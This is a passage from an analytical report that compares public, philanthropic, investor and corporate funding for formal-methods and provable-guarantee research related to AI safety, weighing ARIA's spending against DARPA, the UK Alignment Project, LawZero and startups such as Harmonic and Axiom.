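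US federal agencies have the longest record, and they supplied slightly more of Topos's income than ARIA did in the year to September 2025. The National Science Foundation's $20 million Safe Learning-Enabled Systems programme also counts as federal money, apart from Open Philanthropy's share. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, runs AI Quantified, which seeks mathematical guarantees about what AI systems can do, and PROVERS, which aims to make proof tools usable by ordinary software engineers. AI Quantified would fit the narrow count, but PROVERS would fit only if there were evidence that someone funded it because of AI risk.

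DARPA's budget is about $4 billion a year. On the middle count, a programme that took 1% of one year's budget would be worth almost as much as everything ARIA has signed. But adding up DARPA's relevant spending by programme name would be unreliable. Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception, for example, was mainly about defending AI models against manipulated inputs, and most of that work does not involve proofs about a whole system.

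Britain's AI Security Institute runs the Alignment Project, which funds research on keeping AI systems under control. The project launched in July 2025 with £15 million and had grown to £27 million by early 2026. Some of its topics, such as complexity theory and learning theory, are close to ARIA's theory work, while others have nothing to do with proofs. If a tenth of the money went to formal methods, that £2.7 million would nearly equal all the donations in the middle count, and ARIA's share of the enlarged total would fall from 92% to 86%. If all £27 million went to formal methods, ARIA's share would be 54%.

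The fund is also hard to assign to either side of the comparison, because it is a government programme whose backers include Schmidt Sciences, Anthropic, OpenAI, Amazon Web Services and ARIA itself. ARIA recorded signing a collaboration agreement with the institute in July 2025 but gave no amount. Adding the whole fund to a table that already includes ARIA and Schmidt Sciences could therefore count some money twice.

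The Canadian and German governments have promised LawZero up to C$300 million (about £165 million), which is more than any of these. The full amount would be about six times LawZero's donations, and as with the donations, it is unclear how much will pay for quantitative guarantees.

Investors may matter more for proof software than any public funder. In late 2025, Harmonic, a company that trains AI to write mathematical proofs a computer can check, raised $120 million in one round. Axiom Math, which has similar aims, raised $64 million. These two rounds alone totaled four times the value of ARIA's agreements on the middle count. The technology could be used to verify software, and both companies have said verified reasoning is useful well beyond mathematics.

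Unlike grantmakers, equity investors expect a return. A company they fund can drop verification if customers prefer another product, and it can keep its best tools private, whereas ARIA wants open-source tools. Mentioning these investments next to the wide count would be reasonable, but adding them to donations would make philanthropy look about four times as large as it is.

Lists of investment in "AI safety" companies can mislead in the same way. Protect AI, HiddenLayer, Goodfire, Gray Swan and Lakera raised about $268 million in five rounds between 2023 and 2025. These companies mostly detect attacks on AI models, test the models' defences or study how the models work internally. Formal proofs are not their main business, so a comparison of spending on formal methods should exclude this money.

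AI companies' own work is harder to price and does not appear in grant lists. Google DeepMind has not published the cost of building AlphaProof, the system that wrote competition-level proofs in 2024. DeepMind is also an unpaid partner of ARIA, which credits it with helping funded researchers use AI tools. Amazon has used automated proofs for years to check parts of its cloud services.

The £18 million award that ARIA cancelled is the nearest thing to a price for what AI companies contribute. If Dalrymple was right that general-purpose models would make the award unnecessary, the companies have in effect supplied something that ARIA had been willing to pay up to £18 million for. That is more than six times the spending that donors have published, on the middle count. The companies did not develop their models for this field, and they could raise their prices or withdraw a model. Still, a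 research team deciding what to build may benefit more from a better model than from another grant.

University salaries are the easiest of these resources to overlook, because the staff often already appear in the totals as grant recipients. A lecturer may win a small ARIA grant to employ one researcher, then supervise the work in hours the grant doesn't cover. If the leaders of the 15 university theory grants each gave an extra 10% of their time, and each cost their university £150,000 a year including overheads, the universities would be contributing £225,000 (about $290,000) a year. That is equal to nearly 80% of all the narrow-count grants that donors have published since 2024.
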